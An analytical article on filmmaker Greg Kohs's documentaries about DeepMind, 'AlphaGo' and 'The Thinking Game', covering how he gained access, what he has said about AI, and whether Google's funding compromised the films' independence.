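# Greg Kohs on Filming DeepMind: His Access, His Independence and His Views of AI

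## How did Greg Kohs come to film DeepMind, and what was he allowed to film?

Greg Kohs is an American documentary director who made two films inside DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London. *AlphaGo* (2017) follows DeepMind's program for the board game Go as it takes on one of the strongest human players. *The Thinking Game* (2024) follows Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and the team that built an AI system to predict the shapes of proteins. Kohs has said fairly little in public about how he gained access or what terms he worked under. Most of what is known comes from short, friendly interviews, so much of it depends on his memory or that of his producer, Gary Krieg.

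Kohs came to AI from sport and advertising. According to a profile in Notre Dame Magazine, published by the university where he graduated in 1988, he joined NFL Films, the American football league's film company, about a year after graduating and stayed for a decade. He wrote, directed and edited there, shot games every Sunday, including ten Super Bowls, and won ten Emmy awards. One of his jobs was operating the "weasel cam". The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026) describes the operator scurrying around stadiums in search of emotional moments away from the field. In 2001 Kohs moved to an international production company and began directing television commercials around the world. His biography at the DC Environmental Film Festival lists Google and Apple among his clients.

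He made documentaries slowly, on the side. He spent about ten years and his own money on *Song Sung Blue* (2008), about a married couple in Wisconsin who performed Neil Diamond songs as Lightning & Thunder. *The Great Alone* (2015) is about Lance Mackey, a cancer survivor who won the Iditarod, Alaska's long-distance sled dog race, four times. It took seven years, roughly half of which Kohs spent persuading Mackey to take part, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Alumnus wins prize for documentary on cancer surviving sled dog racer*. His motto is that sometimes you get there faster by going slower, a line he got from one of the singers in *Song Sung Blue* and repeated to Dudek in *‘Great Alone’ Director Leaps From Lambeau to Alaska*. He wants his films to give audiences "goosebumps".

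### The laboratory and the two films

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and has called it Google DeepMind since 2023. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. Hassabis ran the laboratory throughout Kohs's filming there. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported his departure from the post in August 2026, and *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (eNCA, 2026) reported that his new post was chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

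The first film, *AlphaGo*, is about a single week in March 2016, when DeepMind's program played five games of Go against Lee Sedol in Seoul for a prize of a million dollars. The Tribeca Film Festival's page *AlphaGo* describes Lee as the world's most elite champion. Go has simple rules and vastly more possible positions than chess, and experts had expected computers to need about ten more years to beat the best players. The program won four games to one. The film had its world premiere at Tribeca, in New York, on 21 April 2017, and the American Go Association reported the next day that it would appeal to players and non-players alike. It opened in New York cinemas on 29 September and in Los Angeles the next month, according to the encyclopedia entry *AlphaGo (film)*, and later went to Netflix. It is now free on YouTube. It is hard to say how many people have seen the film. The distributor's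 page, ROCO Films' *AlphaGo*, mentions more than 280 million viewers, but that figure is for the match.

*The Thinking Game* covers a much longer period. Its main scientific story is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists could determine the order of the amino acids but had struggled for fifty years to work out the shape from it. In 2020, AlphaFold's predictions in an international contest for this task were so accurate that the organisers considered the problem largely solved. DeepMind later released some 200 million predicted structures for free, and in October 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

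By then the film was already out. The Tribeca Film Festival's page *The Thinking Game* lists its world premiere on 7 June 2024 and a running time of 83 minutes. Campus screenings and a limited run in cinemas followed, then paid streaming from 7 February 2025. The film reached a large audience only when Google put it on DeepMind's own YouTube channel for free on 25 November 2025, to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. By mid-January 2026 it was approaching 300 million views. The newest figures are in a company blog post, *The Thinking Game* (Chen, 2026), which copied 301,913,693 views and 189,405 likes from YouTube on 17 February. That is about one like per 1,600 views, which is very few, so the view count seems a safer measure of how widely the film spread than of how many people watched it to the end.

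### Two accounts of the beginning

In February 2025, Krieg gave the fullest account of how Kohs gained access, in a joint interview with Kohs for the film website Ain't It Cool News, *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*. The two men already knew each other from Nike commercials. By the time of the match, Krieg was working at Google Creative Lab, Google's in-house creative team. Hassabis asked whether the Creative Lab could send a camera crew to document the coming tournament in Seoul. Kohs had done work for the Creative Lab too, and they sent him because, Krieg said, "we knew he was a trusted filmmaker".

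The original request was to record an event, and nobody was yet planning a feature film. Krieg and his colleagues widened the request a little because they thought the story would be more complete if the crew also went to London in the weeks before the match. There the crew would film the "code lock", the point at which engineers stop changing a program before it has to perform. Then they went to Seoul, and "by day two", Krieg said, they knew that they had more than an event. He didn't explain what had changed their minds. If he meant the second day of play, that was the day of move 37, which made spectators gasp and which the program calculated a human player would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of choosing.

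A different story has circulated since January 2026. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that "nearly a decade" earlier Hassabis had approached Kohs directly to ask how one would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In Krieg's version, Hassabis instead asked a department at Google for a camera crew and would apparently have taken whoever was free.

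The newspaper's account retells a Wall Street Journal article by Ben Cohen, who had interviewed Kohs, and it paraphrases the question without quoting anyone. The wording may be Hassabis's, Kohs's memory of it, or a rewording by one or both journalists. Krieg's account is first-hand, but he gave it nine years after the events, while helping to promote a film.

Both accounts may well be true, but of different moments. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that making *AlphaGo* was "our first introduction to Demis Hassabis". If so, Hassabis can't have asked him the question before the Creative Lab sent him. It fits much better as the start of *The Thinking Game*, after the two men had met and the first film had gone well. Although the Express Tribune's article opens with the Manhattan Project, it half supports this reading, since it later says that Kohs's relationship with Google began through commercial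 work, that DeepMind first invited him to document AlphaGo, and that the recording was initially archival.

On either version, Kohs didn't have to talk his way in. With Mackey he had needed more than three years to win the subject's trust. At DeepMind a part of the parent company vouched for him before he arrived, on the strength of work he had done for it. That is an ordinary way for a documentary to begin, but it does mean that the access started as a favour between two parts of Google and not as an outsider's request to look around. (Who paid for the films and who had the last word on them are separate matters.)

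### Inside the building

The first film itself is the best evidence of what Kohs was allowed to film. He was in the control room during the match while DeepMind's engineers huddled over the program's predictions, and he filmed the team explaining move 37. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a review in Sloan Science & Film, reasonably criticizes the film for making little effort to leave the conference rooms when its subject is people, but concedes that it is "amazing that he is there" at all.

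Kohs had considerably more access for *The Thinking Game*. He told Ain't It Cool News that after AlphaGo, he and Krieg set out to keep documenting DeepMind's various lines of research from "behind the curtain". He said they had full access to the laboratory, saying "anywhere we wanted to go, we were cleared", but the crew could not tell any team what another team was doing, because the work was confidential even inside the company. The Express Tribune's article adds that the clearance covered secure areas that DeepMind hid even from some of its own staff. In *THE THINKING GAME*, Elkon introduced a recorded conversation with Kohs for Selig Film News and listed the project's "top secret elements" among the subjects.

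All of this very likely comes from Kohs himself, so the three reports don't independently confirm it. The footage does support his account. Google's notice about the YouTube release highlights the moment when the AlphaFold team learned that it had solved its problem, which a camera had to be in the room to capture. The Express Tribune highlights another scene, in which Hassabis casually suggests running AlphaFold on every known protein sequence and giving the results away. People don't usually plan a remark like that for a film crew, so the crew was presumably there on many less eventful days too. Kohs said they filmed "more head-scratching" than anything else.

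Kohs also filmed Hassabis away from the office. According to The Express Tribune, he did much of the shooting alone during Hassabis's commutes and late nights at home, often between ten at night and four in the morning. This was practical partly because Kohs operates his own camera, and one person can film in a car or a kitchen more easily than a crew can. The credits of both films list him as cinematographer as well as director.

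In the Ain't It Cool News interview, Kohs spoke about "full access" only as permission to enter rooms. The interviewer didn't ask, and Kohs didn't say, whether he was also allowed to show what happened in them, whether any meeting was closed to him, or whether he had signed anything beyond the rule about not talking between teams.

In the best-known story from these years, the filmmakers kept a secret from the laboratory. They had come across what Kohs called a "ragtag" group of researchers working on proteins. Kohs had no idea what folding a protein meant, but he and Krieg read up on it and learned that whoever solved the problem might win a Nobel Prize. They added a card to their planning board for the film, with a marker doodle of something like a medal. To avoid jinxing the prize or revealing what they were hoping for, they never used the word "Nobel" and gave the card the code name "ABBA",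 presumably after the pop group because both it and the prize are Swedish. When Hassabis asked what the card was, they told him "that's ABBA".

Kohs told this story after the prize, so hindsight may have shaped it. Krieg qualified it immediately, saying that on the first day of filming the AlphaFold team, nobody expected a Nobel and the problem looked as though it would take many years. Kohs himself claimed only that they knew it could happen. Still, if the card went up when he said it did, they had identified the AlphaFold team as a possible ending about two years before the contest that made it famous.

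The card also helps reconcile conflicting dates for the filming. Google described *The Thinking Game* as "filmed over five years", and Elkon likewise wrote of a five-year journey. The Express Tribune reported that Kohs and Krieg were embedded with the researchers from 2018 to 2024. Ain't It Cool News dates the start of Kohs's filming of Hassabis to 2016, but that was the shoot for *AlphaGo*. Kohs placed the ABBA card about six years before the prize and within the first year of filming the second film, which puts the start at around 2018. Five years from there runs to 2023 and leaves some months to finish the edit before the premiere in June 2024, so the longer period probably includes the editing and the shorter one doesn't. The boundary between the two shoots is not sharp, however. Kohs said he meant to carry on filming from the AlphaGo days onward, and *The Thinking Game* also covers the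 program's 2017 match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

### Filming what he didn't understand

In a note for the Seoul Independent Film Festival's *AlphaGo* page, Kohs wrote that the complexity of Go, combined with the technical depth of AI, had seemed a barrier no film could overcome. He said that being "so innocently unaware" of both had helped him, because it let him approach the interviews with plain curiosity. He also compared the job to NFL Films, where he could watch the drama on the field and still reach the people off it.

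Kohs found proteins harder to understand than Go, and told Ain't It Cool News that he was "clueless" about much of the science. He would hear a term while filming and look it up in his hotel room, or read the transcript of a meeting to find out what he had just recorded. He usually asked scientists to "Explain it to me like a five-year-old", and he credited them with working hard at it. He and Krieg eventually studied so much that their early cuts went, as he put it, "way over the heads" of test audiences, and they had to remove a lot of the science.

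A director who needs his subjects to explain their work is poorly placed to check the explanation, a problem nobody raised in the interview. The outside check Kohs described was a test audience, which could tell him whether a passage was clear but was unlikely to know whether it was right. This matters less for AlphaFold, because the 2020 contest had independent judges. It would matter more for DeepMind's larger claims about AGI, for which no such contest exists.

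Early on, Krieg recalled, Hassabis, the film's central figure, told them to "Focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it". Krieg found this "really attractive", because for him and Kohs the people were as much the story as the thing they were making. One could be suspicious of the advice, since people who run laboratories generally like talking about their motives most, but Kohs hardly needed it. He had been filming why people do difficult things since his first documentary, about two singers in Wisconsin, and he had already made *AlphaGo* in much the same way.

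## What did he find moving or worrying about AI?

Kohs has said a lot about the people who build AI but very little about AI itself. His comments on *AlphaGo* come from a written question-and-answer for Jackson Wild, an American organisation for nature and science films, and the shorter note for the Seoul festival. Those on *The Thinking Game* come from a 2024 statement and the 2025 Ain't It Cool News interview. All four helped to promote a film, and directors don't often air doubts about their subject while doing that.

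### A contest "with far larger consequences"

When Jackson Wild asked what had inspired *AlphaGo*, Kohs gave more or less the answer a sports director would give. If DeepMind's program could beat a player of Lee Sedol's stature so long before experts expected it, he wrote, it would be "a historical achievement with drama and intrigue". So the attraction was a possible upset. (He may have tidied this up afterwards. In Krieg's account the crew went to record an event, and only found in Seoul that they had a film.)

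When asked about the challenges of making *AlphaGo*, Kohs compared it with his earlier film *The Great Alone*, which explored "the epic scale of the Iditarod" through one competitor's comeback. He said the competition between man and machine offered "a similar backdrop, albeit with far larger consequences". By calling it a backdrop, he gave AI roughly the role Alaska had in the earlier film, as the vast setting for the people he was watching.

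Kohs spoke most fully about AI when asked what impact he hoped the film would have. He first described the people in it, who "dare to risk their reputation and pride". He said that AI, unlike them, "might not yet possess the ability to empathize", but he thought it could teach us "profound things about our humanness", including how we play board games and how we think, feel and grow. He hoped that by sharing this, "we can discover something within ourselves we never saw before".

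Kohs didn't explain how a Go program would teach anyone about their feelings. The players in his film come closest to doing so. Brenden Lake, then a data science fellow at New York University, reviewed *AlphaGo* for MIT Technology Review and quoted Lee's remark that the program would "show humans things we never discovered". Lee meant discoveries about Go, so Kohs's hope is much broader, but he may have based it partly on what the players said.

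The reviewer for Sloan Science & Film wrote that Kohs seemed to accept that machines would help people become "better humans". The reviewer's main evidence was a scene in which Lee, after his win, tells the camera that facing the program has given him a new reason to play. In his written answer, Kohs made the much weaker claim that AI can teach people about themselves.

The Seoul Independent Film Festival note repeats several of these sentences almost word for word, so it doesn't count as a second statement of his views. It ends with the remark about empathy, something AI lacks, and leaves out the hope that follows in the longer text Kohs wrote for Jackson Wild. This makes the note sound less warm about AI. Most likely somebody shortened the text to fit, so it would be a mistake to read the ending as a warning.

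Even in the longer version, he hedged the point about empathy twice, with "might" and with "yet". He evidently thought AI might one day be able to empathize, but he didn't say whether he would welcome it. He didn't return to the question in his 2024 statement or his 2025 interview.

### What Lee, Fan and Hassabis said

Kohs did not comment on Lee's defeat or single win in either text from the *AlphaGo* period. He named Lee only once, as the standard the program would have to meet.

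The people Kohs filmed spoke more openly than he did. After the program clinched the match, Lee said "I want to apologize". Hassabis, whose team had won, said "I can't celebrate". Fan Hui, the European champion and the first professional to play the program, arrived at DeepMind's office confident because "it is just a program". He lost, went outside for air and said "I don't understand myself anymore". When the news came out, his wife told him not to look at the internet, where other players might be criticizing his moves. He then worked with DeepMind to make the program stronger, and joked that he was doing his best "to protect human intelligence".

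Lake describes all of this in a review for MIT Technology Review and asks what it is like to have "a piece of one's humanity challenged." That question is the closest thing to a worry about AI in the accounts of the film, but Lake raised it, not Kohs, in response to Fan's and Lee's distress. Kohs kept these moments in the film, which shows he thought they mattered, but he has not written about whether he found them sad, hopeful or both.

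### Faces in silent rooms

*The Thinking Game* was in one respect harder to film than a Go match, which has an opponent, a score and an end, because protein research mostly involves people looking at screens. Kohs described his solution in a statement printed in Elon University's *‘The Thinking Game’ award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*, which announced one of the film's first campus screenings.

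Kohs wrote that the main challenge from the outset was to present complex science so that a general audience could follow it. During filming he discovered that "the language of science is often unspoken". A room full of scientists would suddenly fall silent for several minutes, each lost in thought, and he called these moments "masterclasses in the art of silence".

He began to film what he called "silent human clues", which he hoped would connect the audience to the science. He listed five: a brow furrowed in frustration, a quizzical look of confusion, eyes bright with excitement, lips pursed in scepticism, and "the distant gaze of deep disappointment". Only one of the five is happy, which fits his remark that the crew filmed more head-scratching than anything else. This suggests that the difficulty of the work held his attention at least as much as its success.

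He had already done something similar in *AlphaGo*. A Go match is slow, and most viewers can't tell a strong move from a weak one. Lake noticed that the film conveys the program's play through Lee's reactions, reducing hours of thought to twitches, gasps and frustrated expressions. Lake wrote that the control room was full of emotion too, "but from the creators rather than the creation".

There was almost nothing of the program to film, and the close-ups are of people. In one scene the team loads a version of the program onto a laptop and puts the laptop in a briefcase for the flight to Seoul, as if Lee could play against the laptop. Lake counted this among the film's "added theatrics", because the program had needed 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors for the earlier match against Fan.

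Focusing on faces is a sensible way to film research, and viewers may see in a scientist's face how badly she wants a result. But they can't tell from it whether the result will be good for anyone else, which is what most arguments about AI are about. A director who mainly follows faces will therefore learn a lot about effort and disappointment, but he can spend years in a laboratory without having to decide what he thinks of the technology it develops.

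At the end of the statement, Kohs wrote that he gradually "felt less intimidated and more at home in this world of science". Much of the jargon still went over his head, but "the raw emotions were undeniable". The context suggests that he had been intimidated by working as a film-maker among experts whose vocabulary he didn't share, rather than by AI itself.

### "A soulful story"

Kohs had this interest in people well before he filmed at DeepMind. "I'm always after telling a soulful story", he told Carol Schaal, who profiled him for Notre Dame Magazine. He wanted viewers to connect with his films, and he wanted "to make people feel". Schaal didn't mention DeepMind and described a planned film about the football coach Gerry Faust as his third feature documentary. *AlphaGo* became the third instead, so Kohs probably said this before or around the time of the match in Seoul.

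Kohs likes his other subjects for much the same reasons. The singers in *Song Sung Blue* appealed to him because of "their perseverance". Faust's greatest victory, he said, "isn't winning games, it's winning hearts". When Jackson Wild asked what he would do next, he said he was filming more people who were "doggedly pursuing their passions", as the subjects of *AlphaGo* and his two earlier documentaries, about a sled dog racer and a Neil Diamond tribute act, had done. What moved him at DeepMind was therefore mostly something he had already found in people whose work didn't involve AI.

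His vocabulary suggests the same. Kohs doesn't use "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the Elon University statement, where he writes about "science" and "scientists". He doesn't use either term in his answers to Ain't It Cool News, where he describes both the Go program and the protein project as attempts to create "an algorithm". But the publicity text printed below that interview describes the film as "exploring the potential of AGI to reshape our world".

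The evidence for this is limited to a short statement and a short interview. Part of the explanation may be that his main story by then was AlphaFold, which is easy to think of as a scientific instrument and raises fewer obvious fears than a machine meant to match people at everything.

### Two phrases that might be worries

Only two phrases in these texts could be read as worries about AI, and both come from the Jackson Wild answers. One is "far larger consequences", which Kohs used when comparing a Go match with a sled dog race. He didn't say what the consequences were, who would bear them or whether they would be bad, and large consequences can also be good, such as a cure for a disease.

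Kohs also wrote that the people in *AlphaGo* had turned their quest for knowledge into "an epic spectacle with great existential implications", which at first looks like a stronger sign of worry. In debates about AI, an "existential" risk usually means a danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Kohs probably meant something milder, because he was describing the implications of the match, and he went on to write about empathy and what AI can teach us about being human. On that reading, he was thinking about what people should make of a program winning at a game they thought needed human intuition. He may have had danger in mind too, but nothing else in the text suggests it.

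Beyond those two phrases, Kohs doesn't discuss the risks of advanced AI in any of the four texts, and he doesn't discuss jobs, weapons or regulation either.

Other people's warnings about AI can easily be mistaken for Kohs's own. A Sloan Science & Film reviewer noted that *AlphaGo* briefly mentions the need for engineers at companies such as IBM and Google to make sure there is agreement on ethical boundaries, but this doesn't show what Kohs believes. The Express Tribune attributes the ominous-sounding comparison with the Manhattan Project to Hassabis and includes no reaction from Kohs.

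The same Express Tribune article ends by saying that Kohs achieved exactly what he set out to create, a documentary that "unsettles, inspires" and leaves audiences with a "chill", but it doesn't quote him as having that aim. In the Notre Dame Magazine profile, Schaal noted that Alfred Hitchcock also claimed to produce goosebumps, but that Hitchcock meant dread, whereas Kohs meant the shiver that comes with strong emotion. A film about AI could plausibly produce both, but Kohs has only said that he wanted the second.

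### What interviewers asked him

Kohs's silence about the risks of AI is partly due to the questions his interviewers chose. Eric McClanahan of Ain't It Cool News had time for five main questions to him and Krieg. He asked how Kohs came to tell Hassabis's story, how the two film-makers had met, whether they had foreseen the Nobel Prize, how they had coped with the science, and how it felt to see Kohs's older documentaries turned into scripted films. Gadi Elkon's summary of his conversation with Kohs for Selig Film News lists similar topics, and risk isn't among them.

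The publicity around the YouTube release added little about Kohs's views on AI. The Express Tribune's retelling of Ben Cohen's interview covers Kohs's access, working hours and taste for goosebumps. It doesn't include his opinion on where AI is going, though Cohen may well have asked him for one.

If Kohs has given an opinion on AGI in public, two podcast episodes are probably the best places to look for it. Broadway Podcast Network's *Director Kohs Talks The Future With The Doc "The Thinking Game"* (2025) is a 13-minute episode from 16 February, hosted by Robert Bannon. The only risk mentioned in its description is the one Kohs took by filming Hassabis "without knowing the end", and most of the rest repeats the film's publicity text. The Jan Price Show billed its episode with Kohs and Krieg, recorded around the time of the cinema run, as a conversation about "AI, AGI & the Future". Its description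 includes the question "What does this mean for our future?", followed by an invitation to listen. Neither description quotes Kohs.

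## Who paid for the films, who controlled them, and do they serve the company?

Google reportedly paid for *The Thinking Game* and owns the copyright. It is unclear who paid for *AlphaGo*. In their printed interviews, neither Kohs nor Krieg says who had final cut, the power to approve the finished version. Reviewers have mostly had to judge the films' independence by what is on screen, and they disagree.

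### Money and copyright

The claim that Google funded *The Thinking Game* and kept the copyright is based on half a sentence in The Express Tribune, which concedes the point before defending the film. The newspaper gives no source. The rest of the article retells Ben Cohen's Wall Street Journal interview, so the claim probably comes from there too, but Cohen could have learned it from Kohs, Google or the film's closing credits.

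The film's later history fits the claim. Google gave it away on YouTube after nine months of paid streaming, which makes more sense if the owner mainly wanted people to see it than if the producers depended on rentals. Google's notice calls DeepMind "our AI lab" and praises the team behind *AlphaGo*, but it doesn't mention who paid them.

(The description of The Jan Price Show's episode with Kohs and Krieg also mentions early funding by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The line follows a sentence about the laboratory, so it more likely refers to DeepMind than to the film.)

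There is less evidence about who paid for *AlphaGo*. Google Creative Lab sent the crew to London and Seoul, so it probably paid for the trip, but that covers only the first weeks of shooting. Editing a feature, commissioning a score and clearing the rights to broadcast footage also cost money, which could have come from Google, the production company or a distributor. When Tribeca showed the film again in a programme of retrospectives, the festival described it as "A Netflix release". That means Netflix bought or licensed the right to show it, which companies often do once a film is finished.

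Copyright affects who can license a film for adaptation, as well as who profits from it. Kohs made *Song Sung Blue* with his own money, and it has since become a Hollywood feature. In 2025 he told Ain't It Cool News that Hassabis's story might also reach the big screen "beyond a feature documentary one day". If The Express Tribune is right about the copyright, Google, not Kohs, would decide whether to license *The Thinking Game* for such a film.

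### The names in the credits

No single page gives complete credits for either film, so the table combines those published by the Tribeca Film Festival, by Moxie Pictures, which produced *AlphaGo*, and by The Film Collaborative, which lists *The Thinking Game* in its catalogue. Some company names come from encyclopedia entries on the two films, and Tara Struthers's producer credit comes from Mansel Stimpson's review for Film Review Daily.

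| | *AlphaGo* | *The Thinking Game* |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Gary Krieg, Josh Rosen, Kevin Proudfoot | Gary Krieg, Tara Struthers; Greg Kohs as co-producer |
| Executive producers | Dan Levinson, Robert Fernandez | Tom Dore, Jonathan Fildes |
| Production companies | Moxie Pictures, Reel As Dirt | Across the Pond Productions, Reel As Dirt, Cityspeak Films |
| Distribution | Netflix, later free on YouTube | Dartmouth Films in British cinemas, paid streaming, then free on DeepMind's YouTube channel |

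Kohs and Krieg both had documented ties to Google. Kohs had done work for Google Creative Lab before it sent him to film the match. Krieg, one of the three producers of *AlphaGo*, was at the Creative Lab at the time, so he came to the film from inside the company it is about. He didn't say when he left, or whether he was still there during any of the work on *The Thinking Game*.

The credits don't list employers for the others. Dore and Fildes are the most worth checking, because film-makers often give the executive producer title to whoever funded the film or represented its funders. If either man worked for DeepMind or Google at the time, the company had a representative among the film's senior producers. If neither did, the film looks somewhat more independent than its funding suggests.

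Some of the distributors are outsiders. Dartmouth Films, which handled *The Thinking Game* in Britain, describes itself as a pioneer of independent documentaries. A festival, a streaming service and an independent distributor all chose to show these films, which is some evidence that they are more than corporate videos, since such outlets don't usually take those. But they were choosing among finished films, so their approval doesn't show who was involved in the editing.

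### Who had the last word

Film contracts deal with payment and control separately, so Google could pay for a film without deciding what was in it. A funder can cover the whole budget and leave the final cut to the director. A company can own a film's copyright but have promised in advance not to interfere with the edit. A laboratory that has contributed no money can still let a crew film only if it sees the result before anyone else does.

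A company's power to review a film about itself also varies a lot. It might check only for trade secrets and factual mistakes, or it might be able to remove a scene because it makes the boss look foolish. DeepMind is secretive even between its own teams, so somebody there very likely checked *The Thinking Game* for confidential material. It is much harder to guess whether anybody could ask for unflattering scenes to be removed.

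Kohs hasn't addressed contracts or approval in print. Neither comes up in his written answers for Jackson Wild, his conversation with Ain't It Cool News or the published summary of his recorded interview with Selig Film News.

The premiere of *AlphaGo* in 2017 would have been a natural place to ask who paid for the film and who controlled it. Kohs took part in a discussion after the screening, and a photograph published by the American Go Association shows him with Hassabis, the DeepMind programmer David Silver, Fan Hui and Cade Metz, a writer for Wired. FlickMovies lists everyone in the photograph besides Kohs, including the journalist, as a member of the film's cast. The association's report quotes Fan on mastery and Silver on what else AI might do, but neither remark concerns how Kohs made the film.

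Kohs has said three things that bear indirectly on who controlled the films. First, he told Ain't It Cool News that he simplified early cuts of *The Thinking Game* after test audiences got lost. This sounds like a director and producer running their own edit, although he didn't say who else saw those cuts or sent notes.

The second is his story about the "ABBA" card. Hassabis was evidently close enough to the planning to see the film-makers' board, but they felt able to keep part of the plan from him. People working to a client's script usually can't do that.

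Kohs also said he had "always been off the grid" with his film-making and had never really adapted to the industry's norms. This is the closest he comes to describing himself as independent. But he was discussing the slow progress of *The Great Alone* towards a scripted version, and his point was that working this way had made things harder and slower. The remark is weak evidence that he was independent on a film that Google reportedly funded.

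### The case against the films

The bluntest version of the charge appeared before *AlphaGo* had even opened. HanCinema's *Documentary About Go Champ Lee Se-dol to Premiere at Tribeca*, a short Korean news item, called the film "essentially an extended promo, made by Google DeepMind". The item came out ahead of the festival and quotes the festival's own description, so its writer had quite possibly not seen the film. It also gives no evidence that DeepMind made it, and the credits name Moxie Pictures. One detail in it is useful all the same: Google, and not the director or the festival, invited Lee Sedol to the premiere. (He was busy competing in China.)

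A reviewer who had seen *The Thinking Game* was harsher. Next Best Picture gave it two out of ten and wrote that films like it "play like advertisements", neglecting humanity to prop up the ego of a powerful mind. The reviewer also complained that critics of AI get only "an extremely select few backhanded snippets of airtime", after which Hassabis and his colleagues reassure the audience. The reviewer is openly hostile to AI, calling it a "truly terrible creation", and seems to mistake AlphaFold for a chatbot, but the complaint about airtime doesn't depend on understanding the science.

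Friendlier reviewers noticed something similar. The Reviews Hub found the film engaging but called it "self-propelled" and "ultimately a celebratory film". Mueller (2017), reviewing *AlphaGo* for OnMilwaukee, praised it as a "human argument for artificial intelligence". He meant this as a compliment, but a company that sells artificial intelligence would presumably want such an argument made.

The most worrying possibility is that Google never needed to cut a scene. It picked a director it already trusted, whose films nearly always admire people who persevere, and gave him access that no sceptical film-maker could get. He then made a warm film about perseverance. Even if every frame is true and Kohs had complete freedom in the edit, the company would still have got roughly the film it would have asked for.

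*The Thinking Game* serves Google, whatever Kohs intended, because the company benefited from the film's huge audience on YouTube. The Express Tribune, while defending the film, noted that it coincided with Google's resurgence in AI. The newspaper also partly credited advances shown in the film for Alphabet's rise to a value of more than $4 trillion by January 2026. That link is weak, since investors were presumably looking at products and profits.

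### How much warning is in them?

The charge that the films are promotional depends heavily on what they leave out, chiefly about the dangers of AI, though both contain some warnings.

Jennie Kermode writes in Eye for Film that "a number of the film's participants express their fear" in *AlphaGo* of where advances in AI could lead. FlickMovies lists Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees in the cast. Bostrom is a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI could end in catastrophe for humanity, and Rees is an astronomer who has written about similar risks. Kohs therefore had two well-known people who worry about AI on camera, but he may have included little of their concern, since Sloan Science & Film found only a "passing mention" of ethical boundaries.

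The Verge's *How will we face being defeated by machines?* made the best criticism of the first film, *AlphaGo*. Its reviewer liked the film but found its closing lesson, that people should fight on and learn something, "a little limited" for the wider challenges of AI. Lee had a match he could try to win, against one opponent and under rules he knew. Most people will instead encounter AI as a star rating they can't contest or an algorithm they can't understand.

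This is a fair point about AI, but it is slightly unfair to a ninety-minute film about a Go match, which can reasonably leave the future of humanity to others. Kermode thought Kohs was wise to keep "singularities and grey goo" (runaway machine intelligence and self-copying tiny machines) out of it. Joshua Speiser, in Film Threat, also praised him for not playing up fears that AI would make people obsolete.

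That excuse is weaker for *The Thinking Game*, since its publicity presents it as the story of a quest for AGI. Stimpson found scenes that raise "the alarming question of the abuse" that could follow once AI has a central role, but he said the film doesn't set out to debate it. The Reviews Hub noted "muted warnings" about machines that teach themselves, and Next Best Picture mentioned critics worried about surveillance. The three reviewers agree on little else, but all describe the warnings as a small part of the film.

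Some of those warnings come from Hassabis himself. He says that AGI will need to be controlled and managed to prevent misuse, according to The Reviews Hub, and Next Best Picture reports that he mentions Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, more than once. Hassabis deserves credit for saying such things, and Kohs for keeping them in. But a warning about misuse from the person building the technology mostly supports the conclusion that careful people should build it. Someone who doesn't work at the company should address whether a private company should be doing this at all.

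Next Best Picture may also have understated how much doubt the film includes. It quotes a neuroscientist's remark that the tallest ladder is no help if you want to climb to the moon, and treats it as one of the film's "metaphor-loaded defenses" of AI. Taken alone, the remark sounds much more like scepticism. People have long used that image to say that steady progress with one method may never come close to the goal. If that is what the speaker meant, the film includes a neuroscientist questioning whether DeepMind's whole programme could work.

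### Do the replies work?

Kohs hasn't directly answered the charge of promotion in his printed interviews. The Express Tribune, not Kohs, wrote that critics who call *The Thinking Game* advertising "miss the point", arguing that the film humanizes something complex and shows processes the public rarely sees. Both may be true, but good advertisements also humanize things, and companies often show the public processes they are proud of.

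A better defence is that the films show the company failing. In *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'*, Crosbie describes DeepMind's engineers discovering, days before the match in Seoul, a bug that could wreck their program's decisions and that they had no time to fix. In the fourth game Lee found a brilliant move, the program played badly and Lee won. "That's when I knew I really had a film," Kohs told the audience at the premiere. Krieg remembers the crew realizing this by their second day in Seoul. Whoever is right about the timing, Kohs's choice is revealing because he picked the game the company's product lost, while a publicist would probably have picked the third game, which decided the match.

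That is good evidence about Kohs's instincts, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. Setbacks make the eventual victory more satisfying, as Kohs would have learned at NFL Films. The publicity for *The Thinking Game* advertises "the crushing weight of disappointment during setbacks" next to the exhilaration of AlphaFold. A company can comfortably show a failure that it later overcame. Including something with no happy ending, such as a lasting quarrel with Google or a researcher who left because of worries about safety, would take more independence. Stimpson, The Reviews Hub and Next Best Picture don't describe such a scene.

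Several reviewers defend the films' honesty, most convincingly about the people on screen. The Verge, despite its complaint about the ending, found everyone's emotions "authentic and honest" and wrote that nobody seemed to care about the cameras. Stimpson called *The Thinking Game* an honest account that "never descends to being propagandist", then called Hassabis "a fine advocate" for the view that AGI can do good. I think he is right on both counts, but the film's honesty doesn't settle whether it serves the company, because it can report an advocate's case accurately without testing it.

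Other good reviews are limited evidence of the film's independence, because a commissioned film can be very good. The Los Angeles Times' *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* (2017) called *AlphaGo* "lively" and "compelling", but its reviewer, like Speiser, Mueller and Kermode, was judging the film's quality and didn't discuss who had paid for it.

The remaining defence is that Kohs is sympathetic by character and would have filmed these people the same way whoever was paying. His earlier work supports this. He told Ain't It Cool News that he made *Song Sung Blue*, about a couple who were struggling singers in Wisconsin, because he "just wanted to help them." Nobody had hired him to flatter them, so Google's money need not explain his warmth in the DeepMind films. A biography published by the Gateway Film Center also says that he brings the same "captured not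 contrived" style to his features, his commercials and his branded content, which is film that companies pay for to improve their image.

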